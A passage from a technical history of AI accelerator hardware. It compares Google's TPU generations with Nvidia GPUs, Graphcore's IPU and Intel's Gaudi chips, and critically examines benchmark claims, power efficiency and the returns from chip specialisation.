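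The CPU results also used floating-point arithmetic for all six programs. Google had written an 8-bit CPU version of only one, which ran about 3.5 times as fast, but left it out of the comparison. Google estimated that if every program had gained as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

All these figures are for busy chips. At a tenth of full load on CNN0, the TPU still drew 88% of its full-load power, the K80 66% and the CPU 56%. Since data-centre servers are fully busy less than a tenth of the time, the saving on electricity bills was probably smaller than the saving on power and cooling equipment.

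### Nvidia's reply

The choice of the K80 drew the most criticism. TOP500's *Google Reveals Technical Specs and Business Rationale for TPU Processor* pointed out that Nvidia had aimed it at scientific computing and training, not inference. Google had also run it with its faster "Boost" setting off, because the extra heat would have meant fewer cards per server. Google found that Boost made LSTM1 run 1.4 times as fast but used 1.3 times the power, so it improved performance per watt only slightly.

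In *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2018) defend comparing the TPU with Nvidia's K80. They note that Nvidia announced the K80 six months before Google deployed the TPU, and that both chips use the same 28-nanometre process. Newer GPUs take time to reach customers, and Amazon's cloud did not offer the K80 until 22 months after its announcement. They also say that the suitable GPUs in Nvidia's next two generations lacked error checking on their internal memory, which Google needs across so many servers.

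Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to Google's results in a blog post in April 2017, days after Google published them. He wrote that Nvidia had designed the K80's architecture in 2009 and never optimised it for deep learning (Tyson, 2017, *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison*). Nvidia's newer P40, which went on sale in October 2016, was 26 times as fast as the K80 at inference. Google had reported that the TPU was 13 times as fast as the K80, so by these figures the P40 was twice as fast as the TPU.

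The two ratios come from different programs, however. Nvidia tested the P40 on GoogLeNet, an image network, according to The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* Google's 13 is an average over six programs, four of which do not process images. On Google's two convolutional networks, one a descendant of GoogLeNet, the TPU was 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80. If Nvidia ran the K80 under conditions similar to Google's, the P40 and the TPU were about equally fast on image networks.

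The Next Platform credited the P40 with 560,000 inferences per second by doubling the TPU's 280,000, but that figure is the TPU's rate for MLP0, a five-layer network, and doesn't apply to GoogLeNet. Because the TPU's rate ranged from 360,000 per second on MLP1 to 4,700 on CNN1, Jouppi and colleagues had warned against using inferences per second to measure a chip.

Nobody published P40 results for Google's MLPs and LSTMs, which mattered far more to the company. The P40 had ten times the TPU's memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's *New Pascal GPUs Accelerate Inference in the Data Center* gives 346 gigabytes per second and a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the P40 needed only about 68 inputs per pass to reach its peak. In principle it could have run MLP0 almost four times as fast as the TPU did, and LSTM0 about twelve times as fast. The 7-millisecond deadline would have reduced this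 advantage. The K80 reached only about 19% of its peak on MLP0 within that limit, and at 19% of its own peak the P40 would have roughly matched the TPU on MLP0.

So by the end of 2016 the TPU had probably lost its lead in speed, but it was still more power-efficient. Nvidia rated the P40 at 250 watts and Google rated the TPU at 75, so at equal speed the TPU did about three times as much work per rated watt, even though the P40 was made on a newer 16-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU* estimates that the new process alone had about doubled the performance per watt of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also sold a 75-watt model, the P4, but its peak speed was less than a quarter of the TPU's.

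Much of the TPU's original 15-fold lead over the K80 therefore came from features that Nvidia could copy. The P40 had instructions for 8-bit arithmetic, which the K80 lacked, and was still a programmable GPU that could also train models. The TPU's systolic array and its lack of some control circuits, which Nvidia did not copy at that point, explain at least some of the remaining threefold lead.

There is less evidence on cost. The Next Platform put the street price of a P40 at about $4,700, and Ian Buck, by then a vice president at Nvidia, told the site that a given amount of performance should cost far less on a GPU than on a TPU. Jouppi said in 2025 that the first TPU had delivered over ten times the performance of its contemporaries for the same total cost of ownership, which would mean Google met its 2013 target. He gave no prices, and nobody outside Google can check the claim.

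The TPU was more flexible than its origins suggest. Google started it because of speech recognition, yet none of the four programs its engineers named is a speech recogniser. Developers moved their models to the chip with 100 to 1,500 lines of code in TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks. The chip could run them all because they consist mostly of matrix products. Researchers elsewhere were specialising more narrowly. At the main computer architecture conference of 2016, all nine papers on neural network accelerators dealt with convolutional networks, the type that had won the image competitions. A chip that ran only those could not have handled 90% of Google's work.

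## 2017 to 2025: TPUs for training, and models that changed under them

In 2014, before the first TPU had gone into service, Google's engineers began work on a chip that could train models as well as run them. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why training is more demanding for a chip than inference. Training takes more arithmetic because it works backwards through the layers as well as forwards. It must keep each layer's results in memory until the backward pass needs them. It needs numbers with a wider range than 8-bit integers. It needs a more programmable chip because researchers keep trying new training methods. It also requires many chips to keep a single set of weights in sync, whereas inference servers can handle requests independently.

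Google deployed the new chip, TPU v2, in 2017. One chip would have taken two to 16 months to train a single production model, so the engineers planned from the start for a 256-chip supercomputer, which Google calls a pod. Four more generations of training chip followed, ending with Ironwood in 2025. Jouppi and colleagues, who work for Google, argue in a 2026 review that the block diagram of TPU v2 still describes all of them. Nearly all the measurements of these chips also come from Google.

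### What TPU v2 added

TPU v2 has two identical cores, each with a systolic array, a vector unit for calculations other than matrix products, and a control unit. Together the arrays reach 46 trillion operations per second, half the first TPU's rate, but in floating point. The engineers cut the array from 256 by 256 cells to 128 by 128 because small layers leave much of a large array idle. In simulations of convolutional networks, four of the smaller arrays used 37% to 48% of their capacity, compared with 22% to 30% for a single large array of about the same area. By the time Ironwood went back to 256 by 256, transformers, which use large matrices, dominated Google's work.

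The arrays multiply in BF16, the 16-bit format with a wide range and little precision. Training adjusts each weight according to a number called its gradient, and many gradients are tiny. The smallest number above zero in FP16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of one billionth rounds to zero and has no effect. Programmers can prevent this by scaling the gradients up and later back down, but that complicates the software. BF16 goes down to about 10⁻³⁸, which makes the scaling unnecessary.

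BF16's drawback is coarse rounding. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1 again. TPU v2 therefore multiplies in BF16 but adds up the products in 32 bits. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the fraction's length, so BF16's shorter fraction lets its multiplier use about half the area and energy of an FP16 one.

High-bandwidth memory replaced the ordinary memory that had limited the first TPU. Bandwidth rose about 20-fold, from 34 to 700 gigabytes per second, and the new chip needed about 66 inputs per pass, instead of 1,350, to reach its peak speed.

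TPU v2 has no caches. Google's compiler, XLA, plans every transfer between HBM and the chip's 32 mebibytes of SRAM in advance, and the program waits for a flag that marks the end of each transfer. XLA also packs up to eight operations into one long instruction, such as two vector calculations, a load and a store. Machine code for one TPU generation won't run on the next, but XLA can recompile each model for each chip. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* that compiler compatibility matters more than machine-code compatibility. Compiler compatibility left the engineers free to add hardware, and Ironwood's instructions are over 50% longer than TPU v2's.

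Early in 2015, while Google was designing the chip, its researchers published batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation. It cut training time by up to 14-fold, so Google's models were bound to use it, but the planned vector unit was too slow for it. The engineers made the unit eight times as wide and added an instruction for inverse square roots, which any program could use, instead of building a circuit just for batch normalisation.

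Finally, each chip has four links to its neighbours, which join 256 chips into a 16-by-16 torus, a grid whose opposite edges also connect. In the simplest kind of parallel training, each chip computes gradients on its own examples, and the chips must add their gradients together before the next training step. They do this by passing partial sums from neighbour to neighbour. The links take up 13% of the chip and save Google from buying separate network switches for the pod.

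### The SparseCore

TPU v2 also had a part called the SparseCore, which Google did not disclose until the paper *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023). The SparseCore is for recommendation models, which rank advertisements, search results and videos. These models begin with embedding tables, which hold a learned list of numbers for every possible input. A table for search queries might have 80,000 rows, one per word, with 100 numbers in each, and a single query uses only a few rows. One model's tables can fill several tebibytes, so software spreads them over many chips.

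Looking up a row means fetching a little data from an unpredictable place, often on another chip. It takes almost no arithmetic, so a large matrix unit doesn't help. The SparseCore has 16 small processors, each with its own channel to HBM, that fetch rows and add them up while the main cores do the matrix work. It uses about 5% of the chip's area and power. TPU v4 ran one production model five to seven times more slowly when the engineers moved the model's tables to the host CPUs' memory.

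### From 256 chips to 9,216

The table gives peak figures from the 2026 review, all in BF16. The operations per byte are the first row divided by the second.

| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v3 (2018) | TPU v4 (2021) | TPU v5p (2023) | Ironwood (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations/s per chip | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 |
| Operations per byte at peak | 66 | 137 | 229 | 166 | 316 |
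| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |
| Pod peak (10¹⁸ operations/s) | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 21.3 |

Arithmetic per chip grew 50-fold and memory bandwidth only tenfold, so an Ironwood chip needs almost five times as many tokens per pass as a TPU v2 to stay busy. That suits training and prefill better than decode. The memory of a whole pod grew from 4 terabytes to 1.77 petabytes. (The review's own table labels this row in petabytes throughout, where it means terabytes.)

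Pods could not have grown this far on the original two-dimensional wiring. In TPU v3's pod, some of the cables that close the torus were so long that they had to be optical, and an optical link costs more than ten times as much as an electrical one. A two-dimensional grid also becomes a bottleneck as it grows, because the bandwidth between the two halves of a pod rises only with the square root of the number of chips. In three dimensions it rises with the two-thirds power, which gives four times the bandwidth at 4,096 chips.

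Failures were the other obstacle. Each host CPU serves four chips, so a 1,024-chip job needs 256 working hosts. If each host is up 99% of the time, a given set of 256 will all be up about 8% of the time.

TPU v4, which Google had in service from 2020, solved both problems with optical circuit switches. Each switch uses tiny tilting mirrors to send light from any incoming fibre to any outgoing one. The mirrors take milliseconds to move, which is too slow to direct individual messages, so the software sets them once for each job. The chips are grouped into cubes of 64, with four along each edge. Each cube fills one rack and uses cheap electrical cables inside. Each of its six faces has 16 optical links. Matching links on opposite faces go to the same switch, which can connect them to each other or to other cubes. Forty-eight switches connect 64 cubes.

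With 99% host availability, a cube and its 16 hosts are all working about 85% of the time, which leaves about 54 of the 64 cubes usable. The switches can join any 48 of them into three 1,024-chip jobs. Those jobs use three-quarters of the pod, the same share Jouppi and colleagues calculated in 2023. The need for spare cubes also explains Ironwood's odd-looking size of 144 cubes, which can run four 2,048-chip jobs with 16 cubes to spare.

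The switches also let users choose the shape of their part of the pod. In one experiment, searching over shapes and ways of splitting up the model found a configuration that trained a language model 2.3 times as fast as a novice's, and one that trained GPT-3 1.2 times as fast as an expert's. When the part isn't a cube, the switches can reroute the wrap-around links to form a "twisted" torus, which raised all-to-all throughput to 1.63 times that of a regular torus on 128 chips and 1.31 times on 256.

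The whole optical system accounts for less than 5% of the pod's price and less than 3% of its power. In Google's simulation, summing gradients took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long on a conventional InfiniBand network, but training as a whole might slow by as little as 10% because communication is only part of the work. The optical system's main benefit is keeping the machine usable. Google began using a TPU v4 pod rack by rack as the parts arrived, whereas a TPU v3 pod could not be used until its last cable was in place.

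In a pod of 9,216 chips, some will also give wrong results without any warning. Ironwood's vector unit uses idle moments to repeat a random sample of its calculations on different circuits and compare the results. Google removes the chips that fail this check. It reports that "goodput", the share of a run that advances the training, was 97% for Gemini 1.0 on TPU v4 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which ran across several TPU v5p pods in different data centres.

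### What Google ran on the chips

When TPU v2 was new, sceptics warned that new kinds of model would soon make such a specialised chip obsolete. Google has published the share of TPUs that each kind of model used, and the mix changed about as much as they feared.

| Kind of model | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (both) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) | 2026 (training chips) |
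|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward and recommendation | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% | – |
| Recurrent | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% | under 0.5% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% | – |
| Transformer | 0% | 21% | 28% | 57% | 74% |

The 2026 review rounds the 2022 figure for transformers up to 60%. It also reports that they reached 21% only fifteen months after publication, but it counts from a conference in December 2017. The paper had been public since June, and people at Google, where it was written, had even longer to work with it. The columns mix training with inference, which makes the collapse of recurrent networks look more sudden than it was, because services in daily use change more slowly than research. Still, TPU v2 was in service before the transformer paper came out, and five years later its successors were mostly running transformers.

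Individual models changed quickly as well. Google released 43 versions of one recommendation model between 2017 and 2022, about one every six weeks, and its weights grew 4.2-fold. The model ran on all five TPU products of that period.

The record is an imperfect test of specialised hardware. Over 90% of Google's training ran on TPUs in 2022, so an idea that ran badly on them had little chance of appearing in the table. This is Hooker's hardware lottery inside one company. It probably doesn't explain why the transformer succeeded, because the transformer's inventors trained the original on eight Nvidia GPUs and the rest of the industry adopted it too. But the transformer moved the field towards even larger matrix products, which suit TPUs very well. A switch to models that decide their next step from the data would have been a much harder test.

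### Why a design from 2014 could run transformers

Google built its circuits for individual operations, and transformers use the same ones. The systolic arrays handle the feed-forward part and the comparison of queries with keys, which are both matrix products. The vector unit then uses exponentials and division to turn the match scores into shares that add up to 1. Transformers also normalise each token's values. Their method isn't batch normalisation, but it uses the same additions, multiplications and inverse square roots that the engineers had added in 2015. A circuit built only for batch normalisation might have been useless by 2022.

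Jouppi and colleagues gave a similar example in 2023. If they had put much effort into circuits for recurrent networks, which made up 29% of the inference work in early 2020, they would have wasted it.

Engineers could adapt the SparseCore to new uses because it was already a set of small programmable processors that move scattered data. They now also use it to combine results from many chips and to pick the largest values from a list, while the main cores compute attention. Google made it more general in each generation.

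The network suited the new models less well. Google left its large language models out of its comparison of TPU v3 with TPU v4, partly because TPU v3's fixed two-dimensional grid made it hard to divide them efficiently among chips. TPU v4's network is a three-dimensional torus, and users typically spread the examples along one dimension and the model's matrices along the other two. Google began designing this network for size and reliability two years before the GPT-3 paper of 2020, so its fit with language models was partly luck. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, ran at 57.8% of the hardware's peak speed for 50 days on TPU v4.

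In 2026 Jouppi and colleagues named six features of TPU v2 that other makers of training chips also use: systolic arrays, number formats that favour range over precision, HBM, custom links between chips, software-controlled memory and vector units. As far as they know, no other maker uses optical switches or SparseCores. Makers still disagree about how to control a chip and how many processors to put on it, and the number ranges from two to 1,472.

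### TPU v4 and Nvidia's A100

Comparing TPU v4 with the A100 is fairer than comparing the first TPU with the K80, because TPU v4 and the A100 both went into service in 2020 and use a 7-nanometre process. Google took the speeds from MLPerf, a benchmark to which companies submit their own results, and measured the power of both chips itself, using A100s rented in Microsoft's cloud.

| | TPU v4 | A100 |
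|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 operations/s | 275 trillion | 312 trillion |
| HBM | 32 GiB at 1,200 GB/s | 80 GiB at 2,039 GB/s |
| Chip area | under 600 mm² | 826 mm² |
| Power training BERT | 197 W | 380 W |
| Power training ResNet | 206 W | 273 W |

In systems of about 4,100 chips each, TPU v4 trained BERT, a transformer for analysing text, 1.15 times as fast as the A100, and ResNet, an image network, 1.67 times as fast. Multiplying each speed ratio by the corresponding power ratio gives about 2.2 times the work per watt for both models. This combines speeds from about 4,100 chips with power that Google measured on only 64.

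The A100 didn't sustain its higher peak speed on BERT. It slowed its clock to stay within its power limit, and at the average clock speed Google measured, its peak is about 283 trillion operations per second. Google offers several explanations for the power gap but can't say how much each contributes. TPU v4 has 160 mebibytes of SRAM to the A100's 40, and switching on the extra 128 multiplied its performance per watt by 1.24. The A100 also keeps thousands of threads ready to run, which takes 27 mebibytes of registers, compared with a quarter of a mebibyte in TPU v4. Each number that enters a TPU v4 array is used in 128 multiplications, compared with four in the A100's much smaller arrays.

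The tests did not include prices or a large language model, for which the A100's larger memory might have mattered more. Nvidia had announced the A100's successor, the H100, by the time Google published its results. Google replied that the major clouds did not yet offer it.

### The accelerator wall

How much of a chip's advantage over its predecessor comes from its designers, and how much from the factory that made its transistors? Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, collected the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. From these they built a model that predicts what a chip should be able to do, given only its process, area, clock speed and power. Whatever remains is the "chip specialization return":

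specialisation return = measured gain ÷ gain predicted from the chip's physical properties

They then applied it to four fields.

| Field | Gain in speed | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining ASICs (per unit of area) | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video-decoding ASICs | 64× | below 1 for the fastest chips |
| Five games on GPUs, 2011–2017 | 4–6× | 0.95–1.4× |
| AlexNet on FPGAs | 24× | up to 6× |

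Bitcoin mining repeats one fixed calculation, which chips can implement in only a limited number of ways. Moving from programmable chips to ASICs brought a large one-off gain, but after that most of the progress came from better transistors. Adding more parallel units also helps, but according to an article for SIGARCH, a professional group of computer architects, that too depends on having more transistors.

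A stable calculation makes a specialised chip worth building, but the finding suggests that designers then run out of improvements, so later generations of the chip gain little from design. Neural networks were the exception in 2019, when their specialisation return was still rising. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field's youth and expected the return to level off.

### What is in the 3,600

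Google's reply is that its pods became 3,600 times as fast in eight years, and that TPUs have therefore cleared the wall. The number is the product of three others:

36 (more chips) × 50 (more BF16 arithmetic per chip) × 2 (FP8 instead of BF16) = 3,600

The factor of 36 comes from the larger pod and has no bearing on the argument. Fuchs and Wentzlaff asked how much a designer gets out of a given amount of silicon, and a larger pod is more silicon, though building it was a networking achievement. Another factor of two comes from comparing Ironwood's 8-bit rate with TPU v2's 16-bit rate. Narrower arithmetic does count as specialisation, but designers can only halve the number of bits a few times. That leaves a factor of 50, but an Ironwood chip contains two processor dies and draws about 3.4 times as much power as a TPU v2.

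Performance per watt is a better measure, since making a chip bigger doesn't by itself raise it. By Google's figures, peak operations per rated watt rose unevenly, 29-fold overall, or 14.7-fold without the switch to FP8.

| Step | Gain in peak operations per watt | Known causes |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 to v3 | 1.8× | Same 16 nm process |
| TPU v3 to v4 | 2.7× | 16 nm to 7 nm, about 40% of the gain |
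| TPU v4 to v5p | 1.1× | – |
| TPU v5p to Ironwood | 5.6× | FP8 accounts for 2× |

TPU v3 has twice as many arrays as TPU v2 on a chip only 6% larger, without a new manufacturing process. The engineers could fit them because they had learned from TPU v2 how to lay out the chip. Google attributes 40% of the gain at TPU v4 to transistors, which implies a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 from transistors and 1.6 to 1.8 from design, depending on how the total gain is split between them. Up to that point, design had contributed more than transistors, unlike in Bitcoin chips.

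Google has not published how much of Ironwood's gain came from better transistors and how much from design. If the move from 7 nanometres to Ironwood's process helped as much as the move from 16 to 7 did, transistors supplied a factor of 2.2 to 2.8 over the whole period, which leaves a factor of five to seven for design. That estimate for transistors looks generous, since McLellan's (2021) *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* reports that the energy of an operation fell only 2.6-fold on average all the way from 45 to 7 nanometres. "Design" here includes newer HBM, better power delivery and switching off idle circuits, none of which depends on the chip being specialised for neural networks.

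So the wall has not stopped TPUs yet, but the figure of 3,600 greatly overstates how far they have passed it. The five-to-sevenfold estimate is also based on peak speeds, which real programs don't reach.

### Carbon per operation

Google's emissions data offer a rough check on how efficient its chips are in actual use. Compute carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per 10¹⁸ operations a chip actually performs, counting both its electricity and its manufacture, which Google spreads over six years. Electricity makes up about three-quarters of the total. Without any credit for Google's purchases of clean power, electricity caused 793 grams for TPU v4, 712 for TPU v5p and 195 for Ironwood. Ironwood therefore performed about 3.7 times as many operations per unit of electricity as TPU v5p, while its peak performance per watt was 5.6 times as high. The gain in use was about a third smaller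 than the advertised gain, and some of it may come from FP8.

The same measure can be used to estimate emissions from training runs. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. With manufacture included and credit given for clean power, TPU v5p causes emissions of 265 grams per 10¹⁸ operations, so training GPT-3 on it would emit about 83 tonnes. (The 2026 review gives 83 million tonnes, but the unit should be grams.) Without the credit, the electricity alone would account for about 224 tonnes. Patel and Singh cite an estimate of 552 tonnes for the original run.

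## 2016 to 2023: rival chips, and GPUs that became more specialised

Google announced the first TPU in May 2016, and within four months Intel had bought two start-ups that designed neural network chips, Nervana and Movidius. Intel bought a third chip company, Habana Labs, in December 2019 for about $2 billion. By Jouppi and colleagues' count, 45 start-ups raised $1.5 billion in 18 months, and the field later grew to more than 100 companies taking in about $3 billion a year. Alibaba and Amazon began designing inference chips for their own data centres, and Microsoft eventually did too. Amazon offered its first, Inferentia, to cloud customers in 2019 and a training chip, Trainium, in 2022.

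The cloud companies could base their chip designs on the programs they already ran, as Google had done, but a start-up had to guess what potential customers would be running two or three years later and then persuade them to buy the chip.

### Intel's two attempts

Nervana bet on a number format called Flexpoint, which stores each value in a matrix as a 16-bit whole number and uses one 5-bit exponent for the whole matrix, so the multipliers can be simple whole-number circuits. This works only if the values in a matrix are similar in size, and the software has to predict before each step how large the results will be. Google's BF16 gives every number its own exponent, so it needs no prediction. Intel switched to BF16 in a later Nervana training chip, but dropped the whole line in early 2020, weeks after buying Habana, whose chips did the same job.

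Habana's first Gaudi chip, announced in 2019, has one large engine for matrix products and eight programmable cores for everything else. Its designers therefore had to decide in advance how much work a model would do outside matrix products. Convolutional networks do little such work, but transformers do more because attention includes softmax, a step that turns a match score for every pair of tokens into a share.

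Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and In-depth Performance Study of Large Language Models on Habana Gaudi*, timed one transformer layer on 128 texts of 2,048 tokens each. With six sets of queries and keys per text, softmax had to process up to 3.2 billion attention scores. Gaudi's programmable cores, which handle softmax, reached 2.2 trillion operations per second on matrix products, compared with 14.6 trillion for its matrix engine. Softmax took over 80% of the cores' running time, and the matrix engine stood idle for long stretches. But the test model was very narrow, with 384 numbers per token against 12,288 in GPT-3. Matrix work grows faster with width than softmax does, so a large model would have balanced the work better between the cores and the matrix engine.

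Replacing softmax with linear attention, which consists almost entirely of matrix products, cut the layer's running time from about 180 to 30 milliseconds. But a model with linear attention is a different model, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. Most developers of language models kept softmax, and Intel changed the chip instead. Its Gaudi2, released in 2022, has two matrix engines and 24 programmable cores.

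Intel told investors in October 2024 that the Gaudi line would miss its $500 million sales target for the year, partly because the software was hard to use. In January 2025 Intel cancelled the commercial release of the planned successor.

### Graphcore

Graphcore, a company in Bristol, designed its chip around fast on-chip memory. Its founders, Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles, began planning the company in 2012 and shipped their first "intelligence processing unit" (IPU) in 2018, according to Peddie in *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank*. Jia, Tillman and colleagues at the trading firm Citadel tested the IPU on a machine that Graphcore supplied. Their paper, *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2019), describes 1,216 small cores, each with 256 kibibytes of SRAM beside it, and no other memory on the device. The SRAM totalled 304 mebibytes and had a bandwidth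 of 45,000 gigabytes per second, 50 times that of the HBM on Nvidia's V100, the leading GPU of the time.

Each IPU core can run its own program. A GPU slows down when threads in a group take different branches or read from scattered addresses, but an IPU doesn't. The cores work in rounds. In each round, every core computes on the data in its own memory, waits for the slowest core to finish, and then exchanges data with the others on a schedule the compiler has fixed. In a conference talk, Knowles estimated that computing took about 60% of the cycles, exchange 30% and waiting 10% (Cutress, 2021, *Hot Chips 2021 Live Blog*).

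This design rested on two assumptions about future models. The first was that they would come to consist of many small calculations, with most of the weights at zero. In its slides, Graphcore promised high efficiency "as ML trends to sparsity & small kernels", and Knowles complained that the TPU depended too much on large matrices. Google's engineers disagree, arguing that two large processors are easier to program than a thousand small ones. The second assumption was that a model would fit on the chip. Jia and colleagues thought in 2019 that 304 mebibytes was "typically sufficient" for many models in use, and it was for image networks. The table shows how many chips are needed to hold the weights alone, at 16 bits per weight.

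| Model | Weights | Size | First IPU (2018) | Second IPU (2020) | A100 with 80 GB (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 26 million | 0.05 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BERT-Large (2018) | 340 million | 0.7 GB | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 350 GB | about 1,100 | about 370 | 5 |

Language models outgrew the chip within two years, and they used large, dense matrices. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a sense, but each of their sub-networks is a dense matrix product, which suits a GPU well.

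The second IPU tripled the memory to 897 mebibytes, which took up half the chip's area. Graphcore still refused to add HBM. Knowles argued that 40 gigabytes of HBM triples the cost of a processor, and that ordinary DDR memory is fast enough to stream in a large model's weights. ServeTheHome's *Graphcore Colossus Mk2 IPU at Hot Chips 33* questioned the cost argument, arguing that HBM was not the main reason Nvidia could charge well over $10,000 for an A100.

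In Graphcore's machines, four IPUs shared 512 gigabytes of DDR, which their cores could not read directly. According to *Towards Neural Path Tracing in SRAM* (2023), all the cores had to synchronise before data could move on or off the chip, unless the programmer set some aside for that job. Streaming data from DDR is tolerable in training, which uses large batches, but is poorly suited to decode.

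The IPU was fast on models that fit in SRAM. To reach its peak speed, it needed only about five operations per byte read from SRAM, while an A100 needed about 150 per byte read from HBM, so the IPU could work on small batches without running short of data. In *A Comprehensive Performance Study of Large Language Models on Novel AI Accelerators*, Emani, Foreman and colleagues (2023) compared six systems at Argonne, a US national laboratory. They split GPT-2 XL over groups of four IPUs, in line with the table, and report that 16 IPUs trained it faster than 64 A100s.

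That result calls for caution because it is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They say that two machines from Cerebras, another start-up, also beat the 64 A100s. But they list 134,000 tokens per second for four A100s and 133,000 for one Cerebras machine. By their scaling figures, 64 A100s should be over six times as fast as the two Cerebras machines. Batch sizes and number formats also differed between systems. For GPT-3, they say Graphcore needed 256 IPUs, whose combined SRAM holds about 70% of the weights.

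ServeTheHome judged that Graphcore had done poorly in the 2021 round of the MLPerf training benchmark because it could not show a clear lead over the A100. In March 2022 the company launched Bow, which added a second layer of silicon to the same chip to steady its power supply, letting it run up to 40% faster. Patel (2022), in *Graphcore Announces World’s First 3D Wafer On Wafer Hybrid Bond Processor*, objected that Graphcore had compared 16 Bow chips with eight A100s of the same size, chosen the more expensive version of the A100, and tested a model too small to expose Bow's lack of memory. He still thought Bow probably beat the A100 on total cost of ownership for many programs. But Nvidia was already shipping its next GPU, the H100, to selected customers, and in larger numbers than Graphcore was shipping Bow.

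Graphcore's revenue was $10 million in 2019, according to XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore*, and lower in the years after. In 2022 the company had revenue of $2.7 million and lost $204.6 million. DatacenterDynamics reported that Graphcore had cut its staff by 21% to 494 and might not survive unless it raised new money by May 2024. Graphcore also stopped selling in China, citing US export rules. The Japanese group SoftBank bought it in July 2024. Investors had valued Graphcore at $2.77 billion at the end of 2020, but Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) cites sources who put the sale price below the nearly $700 million investors had put in. SoftBank has since put $457 million into the company, according to Peddie, and set the team to work on a new chip.

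Too little memory only partly explains why Graphcore missed the boom in language models, because its sales were already tiny in 2019, when most models still fitted. Peddie blames the cost of leaving CUDA, and Reuters' *Losses widen, cash needed at chip startup Graphcore, an Nvidia rival* (2023) adds that Nvidia's dominance had deterred investors from backing its rivals. Other companies continued to keep weights in SRAM after Graphcore lost its independence, with Cerebras and another start-up, Groq, selling SRAM-based chips for fast inference. Newer firms are trying to put more memory close to the arithmetic units. Harold (2026), in *Europe’s AI chip moment*, describes Fractile, a British start-up that plans to stack DRAM on top of the processor and raised $720 million in November 2026.

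### What Nvidia built in

While these companies were designing chips to replace the GPU, Nvidia built the main parts of a neural network accelerator into its GPUs. The table gives peak figures for Nvidia's data-centre chips.

| | P100 (2016) | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 16-bit operations/s | 21 | 125 | 312 | 989 |
| Trillion 8-bit operations/s | – | – | 624 | 1,979 |
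| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 720 | 900 | 2,039 | 3,350 |
| Links to other GPUs (GB/s, both directions) | 160 | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Rated power (W) | 300 | 300 | 400 | 700 |

The largest step came with Nvidia's V100, which used the Volta design. It has 640 matrix units called "tensor cores", and a single instruction makes each one multiply two 4-by-4 matrices and add a third. Each unit does 128 operations per clock cycle, so at 1.53 billion cycles per second the chip does 125 trillion operations per second. That was six times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the P100 did at the same rated power and on a similar manufacturing process, though the V100 was also a third larger. Over the next two generations, 16-bit arithmetic per rated watt rose only about 3.4-fold. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found the same pattern, a large gain followed by smaller ones, in Bitcoin-mining chips.

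Nvidia's GPUs gained shorter number formats as they gained matrix units. The P100 could do 16-bit arithmetic at twice the 32-bit rate, the A100 added BF16, and the H100 added FP8. Real programs can gain more than the peak rates suggest. Emani and colleagues found that one transformer layer ran four times as fast on an A100 in 16 bits as in 32, although the peak rates Graphcore listed for the A100 differ only twofold. A likely cause is that the A100's matrix units don't accept full 32-bit numbers, so strict 32-bit work runs on the slower ordinary cores. Halving the memory traffic can't account for a fourfold gain.

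The H100's main novelty, which Nvidia named the "transformer engine", is mostly a way of using FP8 safely, not a circuit for attention. The chip and its software track how large the numbers in each layer are, choose between FP8 and FP16 for that layer, and rescale the values to fit the shorter format. Any network with large matrix products can use it. FP8 doubles the arithmetic rate, and together with more and faster matrix units it gives the H100 6.3 times the A100's best 16-bit rate. Memory bandwidth rose only 1.6-fold, so decode gained much less than prefill. Nvidia advertised inference on large language models as up to 30 times faster than on the A100. Higher peak rates can't explain that ratio alone, so it probably also depended on faster links and a strict time limit that the A100 could barely meet.

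Those links, which Nvidia calls NVLink, let several GPUs share one large model without going through the server's CPU. Jouppi and colleagues point out that Nvidia states bandwidth as the total for both directions, whereas Google counts only one. Counted the same way, an A100 and a TPU v4 both have 300 gigabytes per second in each direction. But servers of that period joined only eight or 16 GPUs by NVLink and connected to other servers over an ordinary network, while Google's links joined 4,096 chips.

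### Dally's thousandfold

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, added up the gains in a keynote at the Hot Chips conference in August 2023. He said that the inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years, and divided the gain like this:

16 (shorter number formats) × 12.5 (instructions that do more work each) × 2.5 (manufacturing, from 28 to 5 nanometres) × 2 (skipping zeros) = 1,000

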